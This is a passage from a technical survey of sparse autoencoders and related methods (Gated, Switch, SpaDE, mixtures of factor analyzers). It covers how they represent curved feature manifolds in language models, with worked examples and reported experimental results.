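This requires each latent to serve only one feature and the features to lie in perpendicular subspaces. Michaud and colleagues acknowledge that neither is true in practice.

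If every feature is either on or off, one latent reconstructs it perfectly and a second adds nothing. An SAE with N latents then does best by giving one to each of the N most common features, so an SAE twice as large finds twice as many. The loss on a manifold, however, can keep falling as the SAE gives it more latents. The model assumes that this loss falls as n^(−β) for n latents, so when β is small, each additional latent helps only a little, but many latents keep helping. It also assumes that the frequency of the i-th most common feature is proportional to i^(−(1+α)), so a large α means that features quickly become rare.

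At the best allocation, moving a latent from one feature to another brings no gain. An extra latent on feature i reduces the total loss by roughly βpᵢnᵢ^(−(1+β)), and setting this equal for all features gives

nᵢ ∝ i^(−γ), with γ = (1 + α)/(1 + β)

If α is smaller than β, then γ is below 1 and the number of features found grows in proportion to N, as with on-off features. If β is smaller than α, the most common features take a fixed share of all latents however large the SAE becomes, and the number of features found grows only as N^(1/γ). For example, with α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, an SAE with ten times as many latents finds only five times as many features, and the most common feature takes about a third of all latents.

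A single manifold can take up most of an SAE's latents. Michaud and colleagues simulated a case where the most common feature was a manifold and all the others were on-off features, with α = 0.5. When β was far below α, an SAE with 100 million latents found only 3 million features, and the other 97 million latents went to the manifold.

Whether real SAEs behave this way depends on α and β, and neither is known. To estimate β, Michaud and colleagues trained SAEs on artificial spheres. When all the points were at the same distance from the centre, the loss on spheres with six to eight dimensions was still falling at 10,000 latents, with β at roughly 0.05. When the distance varied between 0.5 and 2, the loss levelled off at about 2s latents, where s is again the span dimension. Presumably the SAE then uses one latent for each half of each axis, or four for a circle. The circles in language models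 vary in radius because the feature can be more or less intense, so the researchers regard this result as the strongest argument that manifolds do not use up the latents.

The encoder is a likely explanation. A ReLU latent can cover a narrow arc only if it has a threshold, and a threshold works at only one radius. To be active within 15 degrees of its direction on a circle of radius 1, a latent needs a threshold of 0.97. At radius 0.5 the same latent is never active, and at radius 2 it is active up to 61 degrees away. Tiling would still lower the L1 penalty at every radius, and in the ideal case that Dorrell analysed, one latent covers an entire ray. So the objective still favours tiling, but the encoder makes it difficult. The experiments covered only ReLU and JumpReLU. A TopK encoder without thresholds keeps the latents with the largest inner products, and doubling the radius doubles every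 inner product, so the ranking stays the same. The reassuring result may therefore not apply to TopK SAEs, and the wedges that Bhalla and colleagues found around the weekday circle are what tiling by angle would look like.

The estimates of α are even weaker. Michaud and colleagues ranked the latents of two SAEs trained on Google's Gemma 2 2B by how often they were active. The frequency fell with rank with an exponent of −0.57 in one SAE and −0.74 in the other, which they took to suggest an α of about 0.5 to 0.7. But in their own model the exponent is −(1 + α), so these slopes would make α negative and put the SAEs outside the harmful regime. Latent frequencies are also a poor estimate of feature frequencies if many latents share a feature. A more speculative estimate, based on how language models improve with size, gave an α between 0.07 and 0.34, which is above the β of the artificial spheres.

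A more direct test is to look for crowded latents. If an SAE covered a circle with dozens of latents, many of them would have a neighbour pointing in nearly the same direction. In the Gemma SAEs, only 10 to 100 latents had a neighbour with a cosine similarity above 0.97, and in the one SAE the researchers examined closely, all those neighbours were dead. In an SAE for the image model InceptionV1, a larger share of latents had very close neighbours, but some of these may be plain duplicates, which an L1 penalty does little to prevent. The test is also better at detecting circles than manifolds with more dimensions, where latents have more room to spread out. In eight dimensions, 240 directions can all be at least 60 degrees apart.

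*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence from a real model. It studies how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break lines in fixed-width text. The model must track how many characters the current line already contains, and it represents this count on a twisting curve. Six dimensions capture 95 percent of the variance among the average activations for counts from 1 to 150. The researchers used a crosscoder, a relative of the SAE that works on several layers at once. Only ten of its 10 million latents tiled the curve. For example, one was active from about 35 to 55 characters and another from about 45 to 65.

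Larger crosscoders divided the curve in much the same way as smaller ones, rather than into ever finer tiles. Gurnee and colleagues concluded that the harmful behaviour does not occur here, and suggested that the start of the line gives the latents a natural anchor. They did find some splitting of another kind, in which latents for the same range of counts responded differently depending on the line width. The result may not carry over to circular features like weekdays, which have no starting point to act as an anchor.

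### Reading latents together

An SAE that accurately reconstructs the points on a curved manifold still preserves the manifold, whatever its individual latents look like. The ten latents in Claude 3.5 Haiku reproduce the counting curve closely with only two or three active at a time, though the reconstruction has slight kinks near the latents' own directions. Goodfire likewise says that SAEs fail more by fragmenting the geometry than by losing it. Some reported failures of SAEs may therefore come from interpreting latents one at a time.

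Instability between training runs may be one effect of curved features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs that differed only in their random starting values. With 131,000 latents on a layer of Llama 3 8B, only 30 percent of the features appeared in every SAE, and TopK SAEs were less stable than ReLU ones. Curved features would produce some of this instability even if every SAE reconstructed them perfectly. Rotating the four latents on the circle by 45 degrees keeps the reconstruction just as exact, but no new latent has a cosine similarity above 0.71 with any old one.

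Bhalla and colleagues found evidence for this reading when they compared different kinds of SAE for Llama 3.1 8B. The latents' directions and their coefficients on random text matched poorly between SAEs, but their coefficients on the points of a known manifold matched well. The argument explains how an unstable set of latents can represent a stable shape. It can't yet account for the 70 percent, because Paulo and Belrose varied only the starting values, not the kind of SAE, and nobody knows what share of the unstable latents belongs to manifolds.

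Researchers often try to steer a model's behaviour by adding a latent's direction to the activation. The effects can be weak or erratic, and curved features may be part of the reason. On a circle of radius 1, adding the direction (0, 1) to the point (1, 0) gives (1, 1), which is at 45 degrees and outside the circle. Adding three times as much gives (1, 3), at 72 degrees and more than three times the proper radius. No amount reaches 90 degrees, because the original first coordinate stays at 1. Moving along the circle requires lowering one coefficient while raising another. Bhalla and colleagues think that manifolds partly explain the disappointing effects of such interventions, though they did not test how much of the problem disappears when one steers with a whole group of latents.

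Gurnee and colleagues offer a more practical defence. They first tried to understand line breaking without a dictionary of latents and made little progress, partly because they were looking for the wrong quantities. They found the curve only after the latents showed them which quantities to look for. They regard the latents and the curve as dual views of the same object, but say that the description in terms of latents carries a "complexity tax" because it breaks a simple curve into many pieces and the interactions between them.

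Grouping the latents removes some of that complexity, but their coefficients are still awkward to use. For weekdays and colours, Bhalla and colleagues took the three best latents for each manifold and compared several ways of displaying its shape. Plotting the latents' coefficients, or the partial reconstruction they produce, distorted the shape more than projecting the original activation onto the subspace spanned by their directions. That subspace was roughly right, but the sparse coefficients were poor coordinates within it.

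## Gated, Switch and distance-based sparse autoencoders

In a Gated SAE, each gate controls a single latent, and in a Switch SAE, each expert is a smaller SAE made of ordinary latents. These variants change which latents are active on a given input, but each latent still has one coefficient and one decoder direction, so neither variant represents a group of latents as one unit.

### Gated SAEs

The Gated SAE corrects the shrinkage that an L1 penalty causes. With λ = 1, for example, the penalty reduces a single latent's coefficient from its proper value of 1 to 0.5.

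Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, argued that the encoder both detects which features are present and estimates how strong they are, and that only detection needs the penalty. A ReLU encoder can't separate the two because it uses one threshold for both. In their toy example, the inner product with a latent's direction averages 2 (standard deviation 0.5) when the feature is present and 0 (standard deviation 1) when it is absent. With a threshold of 0, the latent is active half the time when the feature is absent. A threshold of 1 cuts that to 16 percent, but the ReLU then outputs only the amount above 1, which underestimates the feature's strength. Doubling the output corrects the average but also doubles the spread, so an inner product of 1.5 becomes 1 and one of 2.5 becomes 3.

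A Gated SAE computes detection and strength separately:

gᵢ = 1 if uᵢ · (x − c) + aᵢ > 0, and 0 otherwise

mᵢ = ReLU(sᵢuᵢ · (x − c) + a′ᵢ)

zᵢ = gᵢmᵢ

The gate gᵢ switches the latent on or off, and mᵢ sets its size. Both use the same encoder direction uᵢ, but mᵢ also has its own positive scale sᵢ and offset a′ᵢ, which add only two parameters per latent.

Training the gate takes some care. A step function is flat on either side of its jump, so the reconstruction error gives no signal about where the gate's threshold should be. Rajamanoharan and colleagues therefore gave the gate a second, continuous output, qᵢ = ReLU(uᵢ · (x − c) + aᵢ), and trained with the loss

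loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(q₁ + q₂ + … + qₙ) + ‖x − x̂_q‖²

where x̂_q is the reconstruction from the q values instead of the z values. The penalty pushes gates to stay closed, and the last term, the auxiliary loss, pushes them to open for features that help reconstruction. The q values still shrink, but the finished SAE does not use them. The auxiliary term also uses a frozen copy of the decoder, so that the shrunken values cannot distort the decoder directions. The extra reconstruction makes each training step about 50 percent more expensive.

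To compensate, the researchers gave the ordinary SAEs 50 percent more latents in their comparisons. They measured "loss recovered", which is 100 percent if a language model predicts text equally well when the reconstructions replace the original activations, and 0 if it does no better than when zeros replace them. In one comparison on Google's Gemma 7B, with about 24 active latents in both kinds of SAE, the ordinary SAE recovered 82.7 percent and its reconstructions were about 13 percent too small. The Gated SAE recovered 87.8 percent with almost no shrinkage. At many sites, Gated SAEs needed half as many active latents for the same loss recovered.

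Correcting shrinkage explains only a small part of this gain. When the researchers kept an ordinary SAE's directions and retrained only the scale and offset of each coefficient, the shrinkage disappeared but most of the gap remained. The rest of the gain presumably comes from better encoder and decoder directions. A blinded study with human raters did not show that the latents were more interpretable.

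Because the gate and size share a direction, a gated latent is a JumpReLU. It is zero until uᵢ · (x − c) passes −aᵢ, then jumps to a′ᵢ − sᵢaᵢ and rises in a straight line. In *Jumping Ahead*, Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) therefore dropped the separate gate and the auxiliary loss, and trained one threshold per latent with a penalty on the number of active latents. Moving a threshold slightly affects only the few activations that cross it, but this changes the average loss. The researchers estimated that change from the activations in a narrow window around the threshold. On Gemma 2 9B, JumpReLU SAEs reconstructed activations more faithfully than Gated SAEs at the same sparsity, and at least as well as TopK. VAEase, a later design whose units can be curved, also uses the idea of a gate.

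### Switch SAEs

Switch SAEs reduce the compute that encoding requires. A TopK encoder computes an inner product for every latent and then keeps only the k largest. In *Efficient Dictionary Learning with Switch Sparse Autoencoders*, Mudide, Engels and colleagues (2024) avoided most of this work by dividing the latents among E experts, each a small TopK SAE, and running only one expert per activation. They took the idea from mixture-of-experts language models, which use only part of the network for each token.

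A router picks the expert. It computes one score per expert and turns the scores into probabilities with softmax, which exponentiates them and rescales them to add up to 1:

p = softmax(R(x − r))

x̂ = pₑ SAEₑ(x − c) + c, where e is the expert with the largest probability

R is a learned matrix and r is a learned offset. Picking the largest probability is another step that training cannot adjust directly, but multiplying the expert's output by pₑ gives the router a training signal.

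Without further pressure the router might send almost everything to a few experts. Mudide and colleagues added a load-balancing loss:

balance = E(f₁P₁ + f₂P₂ + … + f_E P_E)

Here fᵢ is the share of activations that go to expert i, and Pᵢ is the average probability the router gives it. With eight experts, the balance term is 1 if the load is perfectly even and 8 if the router sends everything to one expert with probability 1. The total loss is the squared reconstruction error plus 3d times this term. The factor of 3 worked best in their tests, though the results weren't very sensitive to it.

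An SAE with 24,576 latents for GPT-2 small, where d = 768, uses 37.7 million encoder and decoder weights on every activation. A Switch SAE with the same number of latents divided among 32 experts uses 1.2 million, including the router. Mudide and colleagues give the largest reduction as 128-fold, with 128 experts, but this leaves out the router. The router accounts for a quarter of the active weights in that case, so the reduction is 96-fold when it is counted.

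On layer 8 of GPT-2 small, Switch SAEs often reached the same reconstruction error as TopK SAEs with about a tenth of the training compute. At equal compute per activation, Switch SAEs with two to eight experts of 24,576 latents each outperformed a TopK SAE with 24,576 latents. At equal width, with 24,576 latents split among 16 to 128 experts, they did slightly worse than TopK SAEs but mostly better than ReLU and Gated SAEs.

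The drop in R² at equal width also depends on which activations the autoencoder reconstructs. With eight experts and k = 64, R² in layer 8 fell from 0.989 to 0.987 on the residual stream (the running total to which each layer adds its output), from 0.846 to 0.803 on the attention output, and from 0.782 to 0.733 on the feed-forward output.

Duplication is a likely reason. Some features appear on activations sent to different experts, and each of those experts needs its own copy. In the equal-width Switch SAEs, 5 to 10 percent of decoder directions had a cosine similarity above 0.9 with another direction, compared with none in the TopK SAEs.

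In *Beyond Redundancy*, Xu, Tan and colleagues (2025) tried to fix this by running at least two experts per activation, with a single TopK selection across all their latents. They also let training amplify the differences between the encoder directions within an expert. They report 24 percent lower reconstruction error and 99 percent less duplication than earlier mixture-of-experts SAEs. Most of the benefit came from using two experts instead of one.

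Their results are less favourable to the original Switch SAE than those of Mudide and colleagues. At equal compute, a Switch SAE with 24,576 latents did not outperform a TopK SAE with only 768. The experts in this comparison had 768 latents each instead of 24,576, which may explain the disagreement, but neither paper shows whether it does. The experts in both designs contain ordinary latents, whereas each expert in a later mixture, SMixAE, is a multidimensional unit.

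### The shape that an encoder assumes

Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Projecting Assumptions*, claim more generally that every SAE encoder carries an assumption about how concepts are arranged in activation space. They treat the encoder as a linear map followed by a projection, which replaces a list of numbers with the nearest list that meets some condition. For ReLU, the condition is that no entry is negative. TopK adds the condition that at most k entries are nonzero. JumpReLU combines a shifted ReLU with a step function, which is itself a projection onto lists of zeros and ones.

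The condition determines each latent's receptive field, the region of activation space in which the latent is active. To be active for only one concept, a latent must have a receptive field that matches the region the concept occupies. Hindupur and colleagues call this correspondence a duality. One can derive the arrangement of concepts that a given encoder suits, or design an encoder for a given arrangement.

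A ReLU latent is active wherever uᵢ · (x − c) exceeds a threshold. This region is a half-space, meaning everything on one side of a flat boundary. JumpReLU changes the latent's value but not the shape of the region, so both encoders suit concepts that a flat boundary can separate from all the others. A TopK latent is active only where its inner product is among the k largest. Its region is a union of pyramids with their tips at a common point, so TopK suits concepts that differ in angle. It also suits concepts that all need the same number of latents, because k is fixed.

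To show how one might design for other arrangements, Hindupur and colleagues built SpaDE, the Sparsemax Distance Encoder. Each latent has a prototype wᵢ, which is a point in activation space instead of a direction, and the encoder compares squared distances:

z = sparsemax(−λ‖x − w₁‖², …, −λ‖x − wₙ‖²)

Sparsemax returns the list of non-negative numbers adding up to 1 that is nearest to its input. Here the coefficients are zᵢ = ReLU(τ − λ‖x − wᵢ‖²), where λ is a learned scale, not a penalty weight, and the cutoff τ is set for each activation so that the coefficients add up to 1. Suppose only two prototypes are nearby, at squared distances 0.1 and 0.5. With λ = 1 the coefficients are 0.7 and 0.3, and with λ = 4 they are 1 and 0. The number of active latents can vary from one activation to the next because it depends on these distances. During training, a penalty of zᵢ‖x − wᵢ‖² for each latent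 draws the active prototypes towards the data.

| Encoder | Where a latent is active | Concepts it suits |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU, JumpReLU | One side of a flat boundary | Separable by a flat boundary |
| TopK | Pyramids with a common tip | Separable by angle, with equal dimensions |
| SpaDE | A patch around its prototype | Separable by distance |

### Tests on separability and dimension

The first test used six round clusters of points in a plane, spaced 60 degrees apart around the origin at distances alternating between 1 and 3. Each cluster represented a concept. The three outer clusters formed a triangle around the inner ones, so no straight line could separate an inner cluster from all the others. Hindupur and colleagues scored latents by F1, which combines precision (the share of a latent's active points that belong to the concept) and recall (the share of the concept's points on which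 the latent is active).

ReLU and JumpReLU latents reached an F1 of 1 on an outer cluster but never exceeded 0.5 on an inner one, because a half-plane that points straight at an inner cluster also includes the two outer clusters beside it. Its precision is therefore 1/3 and its recall is 1, which gives an F1 of 0.5. SpaDE reached 1 on both kinds of cluster, though it sometimes split a cluster among several latents.

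TopK did somewhat poorly on both, even though the clusters differ in angle. The experiment may have put it at a disadvantage, because the smallest k was 4. In a plane, a latent is unlikely to be the only one active in a wedge when three others may be active too. Some of the TopK SAEs used just two latents as perpendicular axes for all the data. These SAEs had by far the lowest reconstruction error, but none of their latents represented a single cluster.

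To test how the encoders handle unequal dimensions, the researchers made five clusters with similar total variance in a 128-dimensional space. The clusters had 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126 dimensions. TopK explained 80 percent of a cluster's variance only when k was larger than the cluster's dimension, so a k just large enough for the smallest cluster was too small for the largest. The other three encoders used more latents for the larger clusters. With one choice of settings, the number of active SpaDE latents followed the dimension almost exactly.

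SpaDE also did well on trained networks. In a small transformer trained on an artificial grammar, its best latents picked out parts of speech perfectly. On the image model DINOv2, some latents did the same for a few of ten image classes, including French horns and gas pumps.

These tests are stronger evidence for the general point about encoders than for SpaDE as a tool for language models. Hindupur and colleagues focused on mutually exclusive concepts, so each activation belongs to one concept. In a language model, an activation is usually a sum of many features, and its distance from a prototype depends on all of them. The researchers present SpaDE as an example of using geometry to design an SAE, not as the best SAE.

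### The three designs on a circle

Hindupur and colleagues cite the weekday circle as a concept that no flat boundary can isolate. Any half-plane that contains the whole circle also contains its centre, which does not represent a weekday.

A Gated SAE can tile a circle more easily than a ReLU SAE can. With twelve latents spaced 30 degrees apart on a circle of radius 1, a threshold of 0.966 makes each latent active within 15 degrees of its direction. If the gate passes the inner product on unchanged, the coefficient stays between 0.966 and 1 across this arc, and R² is 0.977. The coefficient of a ReLU latent with the same threshold would fall to zero at both ends of the arc. But in both kinds of SAE, a given threshold works for only one radius. At radius 2, four or five of the gated latents are active at once, and their sum is about three times too long, so a few wide latents work better if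 the radius varies.

In a Switch SAE, how the circle is represented depends on the router. If every activation that contains the circle goes to the same expert, that expert represents it as any TopK SAE would. But the router scores the whole activation, and weekdays occur in texts about many subjects, such as sport, law and cooking. If these texts are split among eight experts, each expert needs its own copy of the circle, and a four-latent solution becomes 32 latents. The router could also divide the circle into arcs and send each arc to a different expert. Where two arcs meet, two experts have equal router probabilities, so the chosen expert's probability is at most 0.5. Its output is multiplied by that probability and shrinks unless its latents have learned to compensate.

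SpaDE reconstructs the circle as a polygon. With eight prototypes evenly spaced around a circle of radius 1 and the decoder vectors at the same points, neighbouring prototypes are 0.765 apart. If λ is 1/0.765², or 1.71, the reconstruction is the point nearest the input on the line between the two closest prototypes. Two latents are active everywhere on the circle except at the prototypes, where only one is. The largest error, halfway between prototypes, is 0.076.

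Because the coefficients have a fixed sum, the reconstruction is always a weighted average of the decoder vectors, so with these eight latents it can't lie outside the octagon. This is a problem when the radius varies, as it does for weekdays. Points at radius 2 need another ring of prototypes, whereas an ordinary SAE with four latents along the axes would only have to double its coefficients.

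## Mixtures of factor analyzers: one local region per activation

A mixture of factor analyzers (MFA) divides activation space into regions, each with its own centre and its own few directions. Like a Switch SAE, it assigns each activation to one of many parts, but in an MFA each part, called a component, is a single multidimensional unit. Statisticians have used the method since the 1990s. In *From Directions to Regions*, Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026) applied it to language models, to their knowledge for the first time.

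### Factor analysis and its mixture

Factor analysis explains the correlations among many measurements by a few hidden variables, called factors. It supposes that each activation arises as

x = μ + Wz + ε

Here μ is the average activation and z is a list of b factors. W has one column per factor, called a loading, which is a direction in activation space that gives the change in the activation when the factor rises by 1. The factors are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. The noise ε is also normal, with a diagonal covariance matrix Ψ. Noise in one entry of the activation is therefore independent of noise in the others, so any correlations between entries must come from the factors.

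Under these assumptions, x is normally distributed with covariance WWᵀ + Ψ. The points form a cloud that is long in the directions of the loadings and thin in all others. Principal component analysis also finds a few main directions, but *The EM Algorithm for Mixtures of Factor Analyzers* (Ghahramani and Hinton, 1996) points out that it doesn't define a proper probability density. We need such a density to determine which component of a mixture explains a point best.

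The mixture contains G such clouds. It generates an activation in three steps:

1. Choose component g with probability π_g.
2. Draw the b factors z from the normal distribution.
3. Compute μ_g + W_g z and add noise.

To interpret an activation, one runs this process backwards. The responsibility of component g is the probability that it produced x:

r_g = π_g p_g(x) / (π₁p₁(x) + … + π_G p_G(x))

where p_g is the normal density of component g. The responsibilities add up to 1. The best estimate of the factors within a component is

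ẑ_g = (I + W_gᵀΨ⁻¹W_g)⁻¹ W_gᵀΨ⁻¹(x − μ_g)

and the reconstruction is the average of all the components' estimates, weighted by responsibility:

x̂ = r₁(μ₁ + W₁ẑ₁) + … + r_G(μ_G + W_Gẑ_G)

For example, suppose two equally common components in a plane have centres at (3, 0) and (4.4, 1.7). Each has the single loading (0, 2) and a noise variance of 0.25 in both coordinates. The activation (3.2, 1.7) is nearer to the centre at (4.4, 1.7), but the component at (3, 0) has a responsibility of 0.92. Both regions are tall and narrow, so a vertical distance of 1.7 lowers the density less than a horizontal distance of 1.2. The estimated factor for the component at (3, 0) is 0.8, which gives the point (3, 1.6). A factor of 0.85 would match the activation's height exactly, but the estimate is slightly lower because part of the offset is treated as noise.

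Rotating the factors and the loadings together leaves the covariance unchanged, so the data can determine the subspace that the loadings span but not the individual loadings. Shafran and colleagues therefore treat each region, together with its whole subspace, as the unit of analysis.

An MFA can represent a circle in two ways. One component centred on the circle's midpoint, with two loadings, covers the whole plane, but its density is highest in the middle, where the circle has no points. Alternatively, several components can each cover an arc, with a loading along the tangent. Eight of them can come within 0.038 of every point on a circle of radius 1, whereas eight ordinary latents used one at a time leave errors of up to 0.38. If enough components are available, the arcs also give the data a higher probability than the single component does, so fitting an MFA also favours tiling.

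### Fitting the mixture at scale

Ghahramani and Hinton fitted the model with expectation-maximization (EM), which alternates between two steps. The first step uses the current parameters to compute the responsibilities and expected factors for every data point. The second solves linear equations for the means, loadings and noise variances that best fit those values.

The loadings keep the model small. In a layer with 4,096 dimensions, an unrestricted covariance matrix has about 8.4 million free entries per component, while ten loadings have 40,960. All components can share one set of noise variances.

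Standard EM must still compare every data point with every component in each round. *Large-scale gradient-based training of Mixtures of Factor Analyzers* (2023) replaces EM with stochastic gradient descent, which updates the parameters after each small batch, so it handles huge datasets better. In *Sublinear Variational Optimization of Gaussian Mixture Models* (2025), Salwig, Kahlke and colleagues instead kept a short list of likely components for each data point and searched for better ones mainly among similar components. They trained mixtures with over 10 billion parameters on about 100 million images in less than nine hours on a single processor.

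Shafran and colleagues used gradient descent to maximise the probability of 100 million activations from the text dataset The Pile. They set the initial means by running K-means clustering, which groups points around their nearest centres, on a sample of 4 million activations. Training from these means converged in 28,008 steps. Completely random means took 38,880 steps and often led to poor solutions. Starting from randomly chosen activations took only 26,136 steps but gave a worse fit than K-means.

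They also gave every component the same number of loadings, although regions may well differ in dimension. In *Variational Inference for Bayesian Mixtures of Factor Analysers*, Ghahramani and Beal had developed a version of the model that infers the number of components and the dimension of each from the data.

### Regions in two language models

Shafran and colleagues trained twelve MFAs, on layers 6 and 18 of Gemma 2 2B and layers 8 and 22 of Llama 3.1 8B. For each layer they used 1,000, 8,000 and 32,000 components, always with b = 10.

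Some regions covered a broad topic, while others covered a single word or pattern. One broad region in Llama covered film and fiction genres. Moving an activation towards the region's mean made words such as "thriller", "horror" and "sitcom" more likely. Adding one loading favoured "fantasy" and "realms", another favoured "television" and "series", and a third favoured "detective" and "espionage". A narrow region covered the word "National", and its loadings separated continuations of the word into sports leagues, political bodies and historic registers. In Gemma, a region for "developing" had separate loadings for symptoms, countries and drugs.

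These examples are appealing, but rotated loadings would fit the data equally well and might be harder to name. Shafran and colleagues acknowledge that a single loading need not match the main direction of variation in its region.

A language model labeled a larger sample. With more components, more of the regions were narrow, especially in Gemma, but most regions in Llama stayed broad even with 32,000 components. Loadings tended to reflect grammar and form in narrow regions and meaning in broad ones. The labels for regions are more reliable than those for loadings. Three people agreed perfectly on whether 29 sampled regions were broad or narrow, but human annotators' average agreement on the loadings was only 0.29, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

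Many concepts spanned several regions. For instance, Llama had separate regions for happiness and surprise within a larger neighbourhood of emotions. For 670 components from the MFAs with 8,000 components, a language model judged whether each of the three nearest components shared its theme. At least one did in 61 percent of cases, and all three did in 20 percent. These figures would be easier to interpret alongside a rate for randomly chosen components, but they suggest that an MFA often divides a concept as an ordinary SAE does, so someone who wants the whole concept must again group units after training.

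Each unit may still be easier to understand. Shafran and colleagues split 50 activations per method into parts and measured the share of the parts' total length that came from interpretable parts. The average was 0.96 for MFAs and 0.29 for public SAEs, but the tests for interpretability differed. An SAE latent counted as interpretable if its existing description related to the text. The local part of an MFA counted if human annotators found that an activation shared a concept with its nearest neighbours in the region but not with the most distant points. An MFA also has only two parts to judge, the mean and the local offset, and the score excludes whatever the reconstruction misses.

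The MFA's reconstruction error relative to the SAE's depends on the layer. With 32,000 components, its squared error was 35 percent higher than the SAE's in layer 6 of Gemma and about 18 percent higher in layer 22 of Llama. It was 3 percent lower in layer 18 of Gemma and less than a fifth of the SAE's in layer 8 of Llama. Shafran and colleagues' own figures therefore contradict their statement that SAEs did better in every setting. Using the nearest K-means centre alone gave errors 1.3 to 1.5 times those of an MFA of the same size, so the loadings clearly help. Bhalla and colleagues found a much larger gap on layer 19 of Llama, where their MFA explained about 55 percent of the variance, compared with more than 85 percent for the SAEs they kept for their main experiments.

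### Locating a concept

Shafran and colleagues used two tasks from the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark to test whether MFAs can locate the part of an activation that encodes specific information. In RAVEL, the information is a property of an entity, such as a city's continent, country or language. In the multiple-choice task, MCQA, it is the position of the correct answer. They replaced the part thought to encode the information with the corresponding part from another prompt's activation and checked whether the model's answer changed as it should.

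The table gives accuracy in percent. DBM (Desiderata-Based Masking) uses labelled data to choose which coordinates to replace. DAS (Distributed Alignment Search) uses labelled data to learn a subspace. PCA stands for principal component analysis.

| Model and task | PCA | SAE | MFA | DBM | DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, continent | 70.0 | 71.7 | 85.7 | 69.7 | 84.2 |
| Gemma, language | 56.0 | 58.9 | 64.0 | 58.0 | 69.7 |
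| Gemma, country | 53.0 | 56.1 | 60.0 | 65.0 | 67.7 |
| Gemma, MCQA | 77.9 | 64.9 | 80.2 | 82.1 | 92.0 |
| Llama, continent | 74.0 | 70.6 | 81.6 | 78.1 | 81.1 |
| Llama, language | 57.0 | 56.8 | 67.3 | 63.1 | 69.1 |
| Llama, country | 54.0 | 57.6 | 62.8 | 60.4 | 64.1 |
| Llama, MCQA | 74.3 | 65.6 | 70.5 | 75.0 | 91.7 |

The MFA beat the SAE on all eight tasks and DBM on five, and slightly outperformed DAS on both continent tasks. Shafran and colleagues used small MFAs of 25 to 250 components for this comparison, not the large ones described above. They trained the small MFAs on the benchmark's own training data and reported the best of several settings. They also used the labelled data to choose which parts of the MFA to replace, as in the benchmark's evaluation of SAEs. Some of the advantage over SAEs may therefore come from training on prompts from the same task.

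The results are also only weak evidence that the regions themselves matter. On RAVEL, a single factor analyzer did as well as the MFA. On MCQA it reached only about 35 percent, which Shafran and colleagues take as support for local regions. But PCA, which also has no regions, scored 77.9 on Gemma and 74.3 on Llama, where it beat the MFA. The single factor analyzer may have done poorly on MCQA because it had too few loadings, only as many as one component of the mixture.

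When only the MFA's means were used, without the coordinates inside each region, accuracy on Gemma's RAVEL tasks hardly changed, but on MCQA it fell from 80 to 39 percent. The region an activation belongs to is apparently enough to identify a city's continent, while identifying the position of an answer also requires the coordinates inside the region.

### Steering towards a region

The steering experiments used the large MFAs. Instead of adding a direction to the activation, Shafran and colleagues moved it part of the way to a region's mean:

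new activation = (1 − α)x + αμ_g, with α between 0 and 1

For a feature on a circle, moving from (1, 0) towards a mean at (0, 1) with α = 0.8 gives (0.2, 0.8), which is at an angle of 76 degrees. This shrinks the old value as the new one grows, whereas adding a direction leaves the old value in place.

For each layer and method, the researchers sampled 250 means or latents and had the model generate eight continuations of the phrase "I think that" at each of a range of strengths. A language model rated the text from 0 to 2 on how well it expressed the intended concept and from 0 to 2 on fluency. The final score was the harmonic mean of the two ratings at the best strength, so it was high only when both ratings were high.

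The median score for MFAs was roughly double that of the SAEs on Gemma and about a third higher on Llama, except at layer 8 of Llama. MFAs also mostly outperformed difference-in-means, a supervised method that subtracts the average activation for neutral texts from the average for texts about the concept. Using more components did not consistently improve the score. Prompting the model to discuss the concept worked better than any of these methods, as did ReFT-r1, which learns its steering directions from labelled examples.

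The scores were low in absolute terms. In a preliminary test on layer 18 of Gemma, MFA means averaged 0.24 and SAE latents 0.195, out of a possible 2. The scores also depended on the steering method. Adding the MFA mean as if it were a direction lowered its score to 0.124, and steering SAE latents by interpolation lowered theirs to 0.177. Steering with MFAs expressed the concept better than steering with SAEs, but the text was usually somewhat less fluent. On Gemma, MFAs scored 0.84 to 0.90 for fluency, compared with 0.97 to 1.00 for SAEs.

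### One region or several features

The main objection to MFAs is that they model each activation with one component, whereas superposition adds several features together. Suppose an MFA has one component for each of two circles in perpendicular planes. Each component has its mean at the origin, two loadings that span its circle's plane, and very little noise. If only one feature is present, the MFA reconstructs it almost perfectly. If both are present at 0 degrees, the activation is (1, 0, 1, 0).

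The two components estimate (1, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 0). Adding the estimates would reproduce the activation exactly, but the responsibilities must sum to 1, so the reconstruction is (r, 0, 1 − r, 0). The error is smallest at r = 0.5, which gives (0.5, 0, 0.5, 0). The squared error is then 0.5 and the activation's squared length is 2, so a quarter of the squared length remains unexplained. The responsibilities are also misleading, because a value of 0.5 for each component means that only one of them produced the activation, with equal probability, although both features are present.

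Fel and colleagues describe an MFA as a block-sparse model with exactly one active block. Formally, every component has some responsibility for every activation, but they found that keeping only the largest responsibility barely reduced R², so in practice the MFA assigns each activation to a single region.

In the example, training would probably find a different solution, in which one component with four loadings covers both planes and reconstructs (1, 0, 1, 0) exactly. But that component represents the pair of features, not either one alone. With many features, the MFA would need a component for every combination of active features. Fel and colleagues' synthetic data has 128 features, four of them active at a time, which makes 10,668,000 combinations. That is more than 300 times the number of components in the largest MFAs that Shafran and colleagues trained. Even if such a model were feasible,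 each feature would be spread across 333,375 components instead of being represented by one.

Bhalla and colleagues proved a related result about dictionaries whose entries are points, such as the means of an MFA. Suppose the points closely cover all the sums of two manifolds in perpendicular subspaces. Then the distance from every point to the first manifold is at least the length of the shortest vector on the second, up to a small covering error. For two circles of radius 1, this minimum distance is 1. Each point therefore represents one combination of both features, and no subset of the points traces either circle alone. Bhalla and colleagues add that older methods for finding subspaces and manifolds in data share this limitation, because they assume that each observation belongs to only one subspace or manifold.

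The objection is serious to the extent that real activations resemble sums of many independent features, and this additive model is also a hypothesis. If a few properties, such as the current word and the topic, account for much of an activation, then a region can capture a lot of it, and ten loadings can capture some of the rest. The MFAs' reconstruction errors come close to those of SAEs at some layers, which is more consistent with this possibility than with every combination of features being equally common.

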